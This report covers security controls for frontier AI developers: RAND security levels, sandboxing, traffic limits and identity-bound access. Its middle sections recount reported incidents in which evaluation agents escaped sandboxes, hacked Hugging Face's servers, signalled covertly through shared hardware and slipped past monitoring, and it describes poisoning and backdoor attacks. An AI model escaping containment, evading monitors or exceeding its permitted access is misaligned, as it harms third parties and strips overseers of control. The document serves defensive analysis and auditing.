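# Mandatory Security Controls for Frontier AI Developers

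## What is protected, from whom, and what makes a control required

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A security control is any measure that keeps people or software away from things they are not authorized to access, such as a guard at a data centre, a hardware key for logging in, or a limit on what a program may send over the network. Developers have mostly chosen their own controls and decided how much to tell outsiders about them. Statutes, contracts and draft bills now set consequences for developers that lack certain controls. A control counts as required when a developer faces such a legal or contractual consequence for not having it.

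### One model, from training to internal use

Before a model's large training run starts, researchers settle on an architecture, a way of preparing the data and techniques that save computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), calls this know-how algorithmic insights and estimates that better algorithms increase effective computing power roughly threefold each year. The insights are found in source code, design documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who had them.

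Training uses know-how, data and a great deal of computing to produce model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. The weights attract so much attention because nearly all the expensive work is done before they exist. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who has the weights can run the model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, about 750 words. The computing cluster is also worth guarding, since an intruder who controls it can run models on it or spoil the training run.

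Testing creates more copies of the model to protect. Researchers adjust the model, remove its refusals to see what it could do, and deliberately train variants to misbehave so they can study the behaviour. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, lists several such variants and argues that they need stronger protection than the public product. That seems right, because a thief would prefer a copy whose safeguards have already been removed. Outside evaluators may also get access at this stage, and every new user brings credentials, the passwords and keys that let a person or program in, which a thief could use to reach whatever they open.

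The company then uses the model internally to write code and run experiments, sometimes with access to the infrastructure that trains and deploys its successors. The model is now both an asset to protect and a user with permissions, which complicates most security thinking. Public release adds two places to defend, the online interface and any copy that another organisation runs on its own machines. RAND counts these two, along with training, research and internal deployment, as the five environments where weights need protection.

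### Three sources of harm

Outside attackers range from hobbyists to intelligence services. The weights are the obvious target, because whoever steals them can alter or remove the model's safety behaviour. Microsoft and NVIDIA make the same point about anyone who downloads an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

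An attacker can also copy much of a model's ability without obtaining the model file. Distillation trains one model on another's answers, so an unauthorised copier needs only access to the public interface. The hidden reasoning a model produces before answering is especially useful for this. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in the company's own tests, attempts to extract this reasoning succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. No outsider has confirmed these figures, and they cover only the extraction of hidden reasoning. Anyone who pays for access can still collect ordinary answers.

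Other attackers want to change the model. IAPS's *AI Integrity* describes how a single security researcher planted malicious text in public code repositories, and how training on that text gave users of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 a way past its guardrails. In an experiment that Help Net Security describes, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by altering only about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

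Insiders already have valid access. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the cross-industry SL5 Task Force, gave the example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. Insiders also include contractors, former employees and people who mean no harm. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ranked human intelligence (bribery, planted job candidates and plain conversation) as their highest-priority threat. They worried a good deal about staff who say too much at conferences.

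The third source is the model itself, acting beyond its permitted scope. A model with tools can pursue its task in ways that nobody authorised. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 when they hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as CBS News mentions in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Thiergart had argued a year earlier that security teams should treat models as a new type of insider. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn of a more ordinary version of the problem, in which a coding assistant with broad access to the codebase might show an employee restricted material in response to a related question.

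A measure that works against one of these sources may do nothing against another. Encrypting stored weights prevents a thief who steals the disk from reading them, but not an employee who is given the key for work. Vetting staff does not fix a flaw in the login software. A firewall that blocks incoming connections has little effect on a model that is already inside the network.

A limit on outgoing traffic slows the theft of model weights but does little to prevent the theft of research secrets or sabotage. If a developer caps the flow out of its weight servers at one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte model takes more than eleven days to leave, which gives somebody time to notice. A page of text describing a new training method takes a few thousandths of a second, and a person who has read it can carry it out in memory. A saboteur who wants to change the weights does not need to send anything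 out. RAND likewise concluded that extra spending on defence against malicious code does not make up for gaps in physical or personnel security, and that one forgotten copy of the weights on a weaker system undoes the protection of the main copy.

### RAND's attackers and levels

Most discussion of the subject uses terms from the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. They range from unpatched software to extortion to military takeover. Most had documented real-world uses, and the report includes a few others because several experts vouched for them.

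It then defined five classes of attacker by people, time, money and prior access, and scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack vector was for each class. It assumed the victim was an average technology company with ordinary defences. Feasibility varied widely between classes. For example, RAND (2024) estimated in its press release for the study that an amateur might have a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state might have a more than 80% chance.

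The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are based on those scores. Each protective measure first appears at the lowest level whose attackers can feasibly carry out the attack it blocks. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are realistic only for the top two classes of attacker, so a company that has prepared for criminals may never have considered them. The table defines the levels and describes the attackers' resources as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce them.

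| Level | Meant to withstand | Attacker's resources, up to about | Some measures that enter here |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, insider-threat programme |
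| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level groups | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output rate |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

Each level is defined by the result it should achieve, and the wording is weaker at the top. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its attackers. The measures listed for each level are a benchmark, the minimum that the consulted experts thought would achieve the result. Those experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, and others that no system could ever seriously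 hinder the top class of attacker. They also disagreed about how many people may have access to the weights, with some insisting on a number in the low tens and others calling such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A legislature that writes SL4 or SL5 into a statute therefore adopts a standard whose measures the experts dispute.

In its press release, RAND asked readers to treat the security-level benchmarks as guidelines, not as part of a compliance regime. The levels measure protection only against the theft, copying or imitation of weights, so a developer could meet SL4 in full and still have done little about backdoors or agents that stray from their assigned tasks.

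The 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extends the scheme to algorithmic insights. It draws on 20 experts and lists 44 attack vectors, six of them new, including former employees, people who coax secrets out of researchers in conversation, and people who read a screen over someone's shoulder. It adds five security levels for insights to the existing levels for weights. A company can aim for different levels on each, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

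Stolen weights give a thief one model that is ready to run, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the computing power and engineers to use it.

The central defence for insights is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At level 2 this is an informal habit of sharing on a need-to-know basis. Level 3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and level 4 separates the compartments cryptographically. At level 5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The burden on ordinary work grows quickly. Level 4 rules out AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems, and level 5 includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. The study takes no position on which insights warrant these controls, and some of its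 experts doubted that the more elaborate physical measures were worth the money.

### Where developers stand

Public evidence on developers' actual security levels consists of estimates by informed people. In May 2025 Thiergart judged that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some remained far lower. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that nobody publicly states which levels developers have reached. A year later *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier developers broadly at SL3, which is also a judgement and is given without supporting measurements.

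Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes a rule that lets only approved programs run, which is an SL4 measure, and limits on outgoing traffic that partly meet another. But *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts three lapses at the company that spring. A misconfigured publishing system revealed the existence of its Mythos Preview model early, the source code of its Claude Code application became public by mistake, and in April an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. None of these was a theft of weights. However, SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, and its benchmark calls for suppliers as secure as the company itself, so the contractor incident makes "broadly SL3" look generous.

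RAND's own publications also suggest that developers' security work is unfinished. In 2024 RAND named seven urgent measures, such as reducing the number of people with access and setting up programmes against insider threats. It found none of them in wide use, though all were feasible within a year. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, turns the level into 262 specific controls against 31 highly feasible attack vectors and allows six to twelve months to put them in place. RAND would probably not have published such a manual if developers had already done this work.

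There is less doubt about the top level, SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it, and a standard for it followed in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5.

### Four controls

Isolation means running code or a model in a sandbox, which is any environment that limits what it can reach. The sandbox may be a container, which shares the host computer's operating-system kernel, or a virtual machine, which has its own. Both usually have network limits as well.

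Identity-bound access admits only a verified person, program or AI agent, for a stated purpose and time, which limits what someone can reach with a stolen password. The system logs everything done under that identity so that investigators can trace it.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that even the machine's operator and operating system cannot read. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the code running inside. The owner of the weights can withhold the decryption key until they have verified the attestation.

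Partner-disclosure duties require developers and their partners (outside organisations with access to the developers' models or systems) to tell each other and those harmed about access, incidents and weaknesses. These duties shorten the time others are exposed without knowing it, but they do not block an attack as it happens.

| Control | Outside attackers | Insiders | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
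| Isolation | Contains a break-in | Weak against staff who run the sandbox | The most direct restraint, if the boundary holds |
| Identity-bound access | Makes stolen credentials less useful | Narrows and records access, but cannot prevent misuse of it | Helps if the agent has its own identity; fails if it borrows a user's |
| Trusted execution environment | Protects weights on a compromised host | Shuts out the host's administrators, but not those who approve the code | Little effect, since the model runs inside with approval |
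| Partner disclosure | Warns others after the fact | Lets partners cancel a suspect's access | Alerts organisations that an agent has reached |

### From optional to required

The same control can bind a developer loosely or tightly. It binds most loosely as a private practice, which the company does not disclose and can stop at any time.

Publishing a commitment adds a reputational incentive to keep it. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and by August 2025 twelve companies had one, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, points out that these documents have no legal force and that nothing ensures compliance when security conflicts with commercial interests. Many are also too vague for a company to violate.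 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them and found it difficult to tell whether a company had met its commitments. A developer that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would have scored 54%, three times the median.

That vagueness matters more at the next step, where a law makes the commitment enforceable. The statute requires the developer to publish a security policy and follow it, so violating the policy becomes illegal. Because the developer still writes the policy, it has a reason to promise little or to use terms too vague for a court to enforce.

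A customer, cloud host or government agency can make a control a condition of doing business by writing it into a contract. The term can be very specific, and the party that imposes it can end the deal. However, the term binds only those who sign. American defence contractors already work under a clause that sets cybersecurity requirements for protecting defence information.

Under a statutory duty, the legislature itself requires every developer above some threshold to maintain security. It can write a prescriptive rule, which names the control ("keep weights in a trusted execution environment"), or an outcome rule, which names the result ("keep weights safe from organised crime") and lets the developer choose the means. RAND recognised risks in both approaches when it designed its benchmarks. Organisations can follow a flexible framework and still be insecure, while a detailed framework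 can lead them to focus on the listed controls instead of their own particular weaknesses.

An audited duty adds an independent party who checks that the developer complies. Without that check, the regulator relies on what the developer chooses to tell it. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, in fields from nuclear power to payment cards, and found that such regimes need four elements: a capable lead body, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. Security gaps were more frequent where one of these was poorly developed.

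These steps are not strictly ordered by strength. A contract that gives the customer a right of inspection may constrain a developer more than a statute that nobody enforces, and the same control can be a contract term for one developer and a voluntary practice for another. Mitch and colleagues ranked the broad approaches by the security they would probably deliver, from most to least: government-enforced standards, authorisation for federal use, industry certification and self-regulation. They ranked the burden on companies in roughly the same order, from heaviest to lightest. Both rankings are their own judgements, drawn from other industries, and they concede that frontier AI has too little record of security failures causing wide social harm to test them.

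## Isolating models and code with containers, virtual machines and network limits

When a frontier model carries out a task on a computer, the servers that hold its weights generate text, including commands. A separate computer, called the sandbox, usually executes those commands. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), for example, describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out actions such as editing a presentation.

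Developers need isolation around the sandbox, so that commands can reach only what the task requires, and around the servers that hold the model weights, so that an intruder cannot send the model out. Containers, virtual machines and network limits serve both purposes, and a careful developer layers them so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the next.

### Containers

A program has to go through the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware, to open a file, start another program or send data over the network. A container restricts what the kernel lets a program do. The kernel shows the program only its own set of files, processes and network connections, limits its memory and processor time, and blocks some kinds of request altogether. In LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI*, Alex Zenla, founder of the security company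 Edera, lists the Linux features behind these restrictions (namespaces, control groups and security modules) and points out that a critical kernel bug can undermine them all. The container shares the kernel and the processor with its host and with every other container on the machine. It also shares any folders or passwords that somebody has passed in.

Container isolation is enough to stop accidents and the simpler kinds of malicious code. If a model writes a command that deletes every file within reach, only the container's files disappear, and the developer can start a new container. A runaway experiment cannot use up the host's memory. Code that searches the disk for login keys finds none unless someone has left them in the container.

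A serious kernel bug is a bigger problem because code that exploits it can take over the host and all its containers. Zenla's company sells an alternative to ordinary containers, so she has an interest in stressing this. But Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* makes the same point, citing recent kernel flaws that let an ordinary user gain administrator rights.

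Containers slow programs down only a little, since they don't have to start a second operating system. Their main drawback is inconvenience. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that Codex, the company's coding tool, does not use them on customers' computers because developers adapt their laptops over time, and rebuilding that set-up inside a container takes work. Codex instead applies the operating system's own restrictions to commands where they already run. By default, a command can write inside the project folder and read most of the computer, but cannot use the network.

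Each of those defaults is a compromise. Codex allows commands to read files outside the project folder, and many ordinary tools would stop working without that access. However, a command may also be able to read a configuration file that contains a password. OpenAI also concedes that a harmful command could alter software inside the project that the user later runs outside the sandbox.

### Virtual machines

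A virtual machine has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor simulates hardware, and a complete operating system runs on it. A kernel attack that would let code escape a container therefore gives it control of only the simulated computer. To reach the host, the code must also defeat the hypervisor, which offers far fewer functions than a full kernel and so tends to have fewer places for bugs.

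Hypervisors also have bugs. In autumn 2026, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research environments, and the agents found ways out of virtual machines, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). They also found that agents on supposedly separate tasks could signal to one another through shared hardware. A developer can prevent this signalling by giving each task its own physical machine, but that is expensive.

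A virtual machine also doesn't protect its contents from whoever runs the host. Trusted execution environments are designed to provide that protection. If the virtual machine has an open internet connection, code inside it can attack other people's systems as it could from any other computer.

The extra operating system uses memory and takes time to start. Developers can reduce both with a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine that starts in hundreds of milliseconds, according to Fedora Magazine. Half a second of start-up across ten million short training tasks adds up to about 58 days of machine time, which a company with thousands of machines would hardly notice. The small annoyances are probably a bigger burden. In the set-up that Fedora Magazine describes, the system may kill programs that exceed the small default memory allowance. The microVM also ignores the user account chosen in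 its configuration and runs with full administrator rights until somebody changes this.

### Network perimeters

A network perimeter is a set of rules about which connections may enter or leave a network. A strict perimeter allows connections only to a short list of approved destinations and sends all permitted traffic through a gateway that records it. Developers can also divide the network into segments, so that breaking into one does not give an attacker access to the others.

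The network perimeter limits harm to outsiders even when the layers inside it fail. Code that escapes its virtual machine cannot upload stolen files or attack another company if no connection leads out. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats control of outgoing connections as mandatory for coding agents, along with blocks on writing outside the project folder and on changing configuration files, but only recommends a separate kernel. These priorities suit the threat NVIDIA had in mind, an agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page, because the attacker needs a connection to receive the stolen data. They are less suited to a highly capable model that probes its own boundary, because the kernel is also a target for such a model.

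Every approved destination is a weak point, because allowing a connection also allows harmful uses of it. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an attempt by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, to address this. Its tool sends an agent's commands, code and network traffic through checkpoints that share one history, so a rule can depend on what the agent has already done. It can, for instance, block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a file of customer data, or cap payments at $100 a day. The gateway also holds the real passwords and gives the agent placeholders that would be useless to a thief.

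These checks need a lot of extra code, and Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that a bug in it could let an agent bypass the rules. Strands Box was still a preview for Mac computers in October 2026, so it shows that such rules are possible but not that they would work across a frontier developer's clusters.

Of the three layers, the network perimeter interferes most with daily work. Researchers download software and consult documentation, and a model learning to browse needs web pages to practise on. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), an anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote that training draws on many different resources and tools and that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the environments. Any of those changes may require a new exception to the rules. The engineer still considered sandboxing a tractable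 problem, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

The most extreme form of network isolation is an air gap, which leaves no connection to the outside. InfoCom also cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that air-gapping AI data centres would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in places such as Iowa. He doubted that the security gain would justify this for a company acting alone. His objection applies to air-gapping a whole data centre. A developer can instead block internet access from its sandboxes, which is much cheaper and lets staff keep working remotely.

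The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns against relying on any perimeter. Its *Issue Brief* on basic security practices advises members to assume that threats may already be inside the network. Developers should never trust a machine solely because of its place on the network, and should also check the identity of the user and the device.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

Some traffic has to leave the weight servers, at least the model's answers. Developers can still limit how fast data leaves, which works because weight files are far larger than text.

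A model with 1 trillion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits at 8 bits per byte. Copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit (1 billion bits) a second takes 16,000 seconds, about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits a second, it takes 1.6 million seconds, about 18.5 days.

| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Share copied after one hour |
|---|---|---|
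| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | All of it |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 22.5% |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 2.3% |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 0.23% |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 0.02% |

Honest users would barely notice a tight limit on outgoing text. A thousand tokens take up about 4,500 bytes, so a cluster that produces 100,000 tokens a second sends out less than 4 megabits a second. Images, video and technical overhead would raise that figure, but customers would still need far less bandwidth than someone trying to steal the model.

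The delay gives defenders time to notice the transfer and stop it before it finishes, and an incomplete weight file is generally of little use. But the limit only helps if someone is monitoring transfers. On RAND's scale, a cybercrime syndicate can spend several months on an operation and a state-level group a year, so either could wait 18.5 days for an undetected copy to finish.

The calculation also assumes a certain file size and a single route out. A thief who accepts a less precise copy, at half a byte per parameter, can move the resulting 500 gigabytes in 4.6 days at 10 megabits a second. If the limit applies to each connection separately, ten connections can move the full file in 1.9 days. Someone who removes a storage drive avoids the network altogether. As the earlier page-of-text example showed, no practical limit protects research secrets.

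Developers also have to move weights to other data centres or cloud partners. At 10 megabits a second, their own transfer would take 18.5 days too, so they need a faster channel for legitimate copies. The limit then protects the weights no better than the rules about who may open that channel.

Anthropic adopted network limits in May 2025 as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections defined in its own policy. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the company announced the protections on 22 May, when it applied them to its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's report on the standard lists controls on outgoing bandwidth, a requirement that two people authorise certain actions, controls on the software that staff computers may run, and procedures for approving changes.

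Anthropic's explanation, quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, relies on the same arithmetic. The company expected to reach limits so low that stealing the weights before detection would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. In May 2025 this was still a goal, and the passage doesn't give the speed, which determines whether a thief needs an afternoon or almost three weeks. The standard was aimed at non-state attackers, and the policy behind it excluded sophisticated insiders from its scope.

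The limits were still in use in February 2026, according to the Anthropic risk report mentioned earlier. They only partly meet the corresponding SL4 measure, which requires the limit to be enforced in hardware, where an intruder with administrator rights cannot simply raise it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, to decide which safeguards they would need before release. One test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks.

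The models ran with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to test the full extent of the cyber risk, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The protections around its public products were absent, and the systems that normally check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble did not cover these evaluations. Containment therefore depended almost entirely on isolation. In a later test, OpenAI found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make them over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

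Isolation failed, and the agents reached the internet, then the systems of other companies and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team opened an incident and repaired the affected service, but the response leaders did not understand the extent of the agents' behaviour. The cybersecurity evaluations then resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's technical report that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

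Hugging Face later traced the first recorded action of the attack to 02:28 UTC on 9 July, according to Dubach. The agents entered its production systems on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. The daily totals in its report add up to 17,613 actions. An internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release carried out most of the attack, with some help from agents running GPT-5.6 Sol.

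The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity. Its investigators linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its models were behind the attack. Alspach (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that OpenAI raised the number of outside services affected to four on 29 July.

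The developer's own alarm went off ten days after the first recorded action, six days after the victim had found and stopped the attack. OpenAI does not report any theft of weights, but the delay shows how much a traffic limit depends on detection. In ten days, a thief limited to 10 megabits a second would have copied more than half of the 2-terabyte file in the example. At 100 megabits a second, the thief would have copied the whole file in under two days.

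### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first responded by pausing some research work, then examined each workload that runs code before letting it resume. It also began moving untrusted code into stronger sandboxes. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that this requirement extends to software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. OpenAI also set a goal that no single break-in should be enough to open a route to the internet.

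OpenAI made a larger change by training frontier models without live internet access. It stored and indexed a large collection of web pages so models can still practise searching, browsing and using applications without touching a real site. Models keep their browsers and coding tools but may communicate only with approved agents. Campbell (2026) covered the announcement on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. According to InfoCom, Anthropic had begun to restrict live internet access for its newest models two weeks earlier.

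The offline set-up had already failed once. On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to reach the live internet, and OpenAI paused its frontier training until 1 October. During the pause it had teams of its most capable agents look for weaknesses, which is how it learned of the flaws in its virtual machines. According to the company's summary, reproduced by ETV Bharat, the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors. There may still be a route that is difficult to use, or one that the monitors would notice. OpenAI also chose the attackers and judged the results itself.

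By November the company had settled on three layers for research, which match those described above: a sandbox with few permissions, a virtual machine around it, and a boundary at the network and cloud account level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presents these layers as one part of a wider system, in which monitoring does much of what isolation used to do alone.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how that monitoring works in stages. Probes look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full record and decide whether to call a person. OpenAI says the system now covers all its frontier reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores) and all evaluations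 of those models.

When OpenAI replayed the July activity through this system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging but overstates the system's ability, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring with that incident in mind. The September escape is better evidence because nobody knew in advance what to look for. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

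Eighteen minutes is quick for a security team, but an agent can do a lot in that time. The July attackers averaged between two and three recorded actions a minute, or about fifty in eighteen minutes. OpenAI has therefore tried to stop its models faster. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work now stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt the output of any research job within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). The stop control is built into the servers that run the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't written its own.

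IT之家 also relays OpenAI's conclusion that the July incident showed sandboxing alone cannot restrain highly capable models. The record supports this conclusion, since a boundary failed in July, a stronger one failed in September, and the tests that followed found more flaws. Sandboxing would be insufficient even with a perfect boundary, because isolation weakens as a model becomes useful. Once OpenAI deploys a model internally, employees give it more access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. The company then depends more on the model's training, on protections in the surrounding systems and on monitoring.

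Isolation is no less important during research. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. These models are the least certain to behave well, and they also have the least need for live internet access.

### What an auditor could check

Auditors have no settled standard for verifying isolation, as the chief executive of Coder, a software company, complains in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*. He notes that even RAND's security levels do not measure whether a sandbox will contain an agent. He also believes that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the course of the July incident, but OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. If so, a developer can sincerely believe that its sandbox is sound and be wrong, which strengthens the case for outside checks.

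The scheme he favours dates from March 2026 and is still under community review. It divides a sandbox into seven layers:

- separation from the host
- limits on memory, processor time and other resources
- access to files
- access to the network
- handling of passwords and keys
- control over destructive or unauthorised actions
- records of what happened

Each layer has a strength score from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means nothing enforces the limit, and 1 means the program inside can ignore it. At 2, the program cannot get around the limit, but an operator can change it. At 3, the kernel enforces the limit irreversibly. A score of 4 is for structural limits, presumably such as a machine with no network connection.

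The difference between scores of 2 and 3 is especially useful when auditing a frontier developer, because the threats include staff and intruders with staff credentials. For each limit that scores 2, the auditor can ask who can change it, whether one person can do so alone, and when someone last did.

The auditor should compare the running configuration with the written policy, since the September escape came from a configuration error. Inspecting a sample of sandboxes without notice would reveal forgotten exceptions to the network rules. The auditor can also measure a traffic limit by sending out a dummy file. At 10 megabits a second, a 9-gigabyte file takes two hours. If it arrives in 72 seconds, the real limit is 1 gigabit a second. Repeating the test over several connections at once shows whether the limit applies to their combined traffic.

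Configuration checks only find mistakes someone thought to look for, so the auditor also needs evidence from people who have tried to break out of the sandbox. The Frontier Model Forum recommends simulated attacks, security reviews before a system goes into use and after significant changes, and independent audits even where they aren't required. For a frontier developer, the testers would need models at least as capable as those the sandbox will hold, with safeguards reduced to the same degree. An outside firm may be unable to get such models without the developer's help, but tests run by the developer may not be independent. One workable compromise is for the developer to supply the models and computing power while outsiders choose the targets and write the report.

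The results also go out of date with each new model. OpenAI has reserved computing power for continuous testing and uses the results when deciding whether training can proceed. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. An auditor could ask for that documentation and check that its tests used the current model.

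Logs show whether the controls worked on ordinary days. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events after the July attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Without such records, nobody could have dated the intrusion to the minute. Logs must be complete and stored where neither an agent nor an intruder can alter them. Even a tool designed around a shared history can have gaps. In Strands Box, files that the user opens to the agent directly never appear in the record, according to Help Net Security.

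The coverage of monitoring deserves as much attention as its quality. In July, OpenAI monitored many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not the evaluations behind the attack. By OpenAI's analysis, the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An auditor can check coverage by requesting a list of every job that ran code in a given month and comparing it with the list of monitored jobs.

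The security engineer akingscote (2026) argues in *Sandboxing and AI* that the hard part of containment is now processing millions of early signals in real time and acting on them. An auditor can test whether a developer does this by tracing a few past alerts from the first signal to the person who had the authority to stop the run. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and the auditor could check the timestamps to see whether they do.

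## Tying access to a verified identity

Even well-isolated weight servers must be accessible to some people and programs. Researchers train the model further, engineers move it between data centres, and other servers load it to answer customers. With identity-bound access, the developer allows or refuses each request based on the verified identity of the person or program making it.

### One request to read the weights

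A researcher who wants to fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) first has to prove who she is. A password is weak proof. RAND cites figures showing that 6% of all passwords come from the 1,000 most common ones, and that 62% of employees share passwords by text message or email. A code sent to her phone adds less protection than many people assume, since criminals can reportedly rent, for $400 a month, a phishing service that gets around such codes.

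A hardware security key stops that kind of phishing. The key signs a challenge from the login page and ties the signature to the page's real address, so a fake page collects nothing that works on the real one. RAND's SL2 benchmark requires hardware keys for sensitive actions. The researcher has to use her key for every such action, or at least for any action that comes more than a short period, such as 60 seconds, after she last used it.

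The system then checks her computer. In the breach of the password manager LastPass, attackers installed keystroke-recording software on an employee's personal computer and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. If only company-managed machines can connect, a thief who has the password but not the laptop cannot get in. The check can also block machines with known flaws. Under SL2, a device has about seven days to install a security update before it loses access. Malware that exploits an undiscovered flaw would still get through, because her laptop would pass the check.

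Next, the system checks whether her current project requires these weights. This check applies the principle of least privilege, which gives each person only the access their work needs. It stops a curious or disgruntled employee who has a valid login but doesn't need the weights for work, and it limits what a thief can do with a stolen account, such as a recruiter's.

At SL3, even approved researchers cannot read the weight file directly. They work through an interface that runs their data through the model and passes corrections back. Such interfaces are easy to get wrong. If a function returns even a single weight, a program can call it repeatedly to copy the whole model. RAND warns that an engineer could also extract the weights through an interface that lets users choose any formula for scoring the model's errors.

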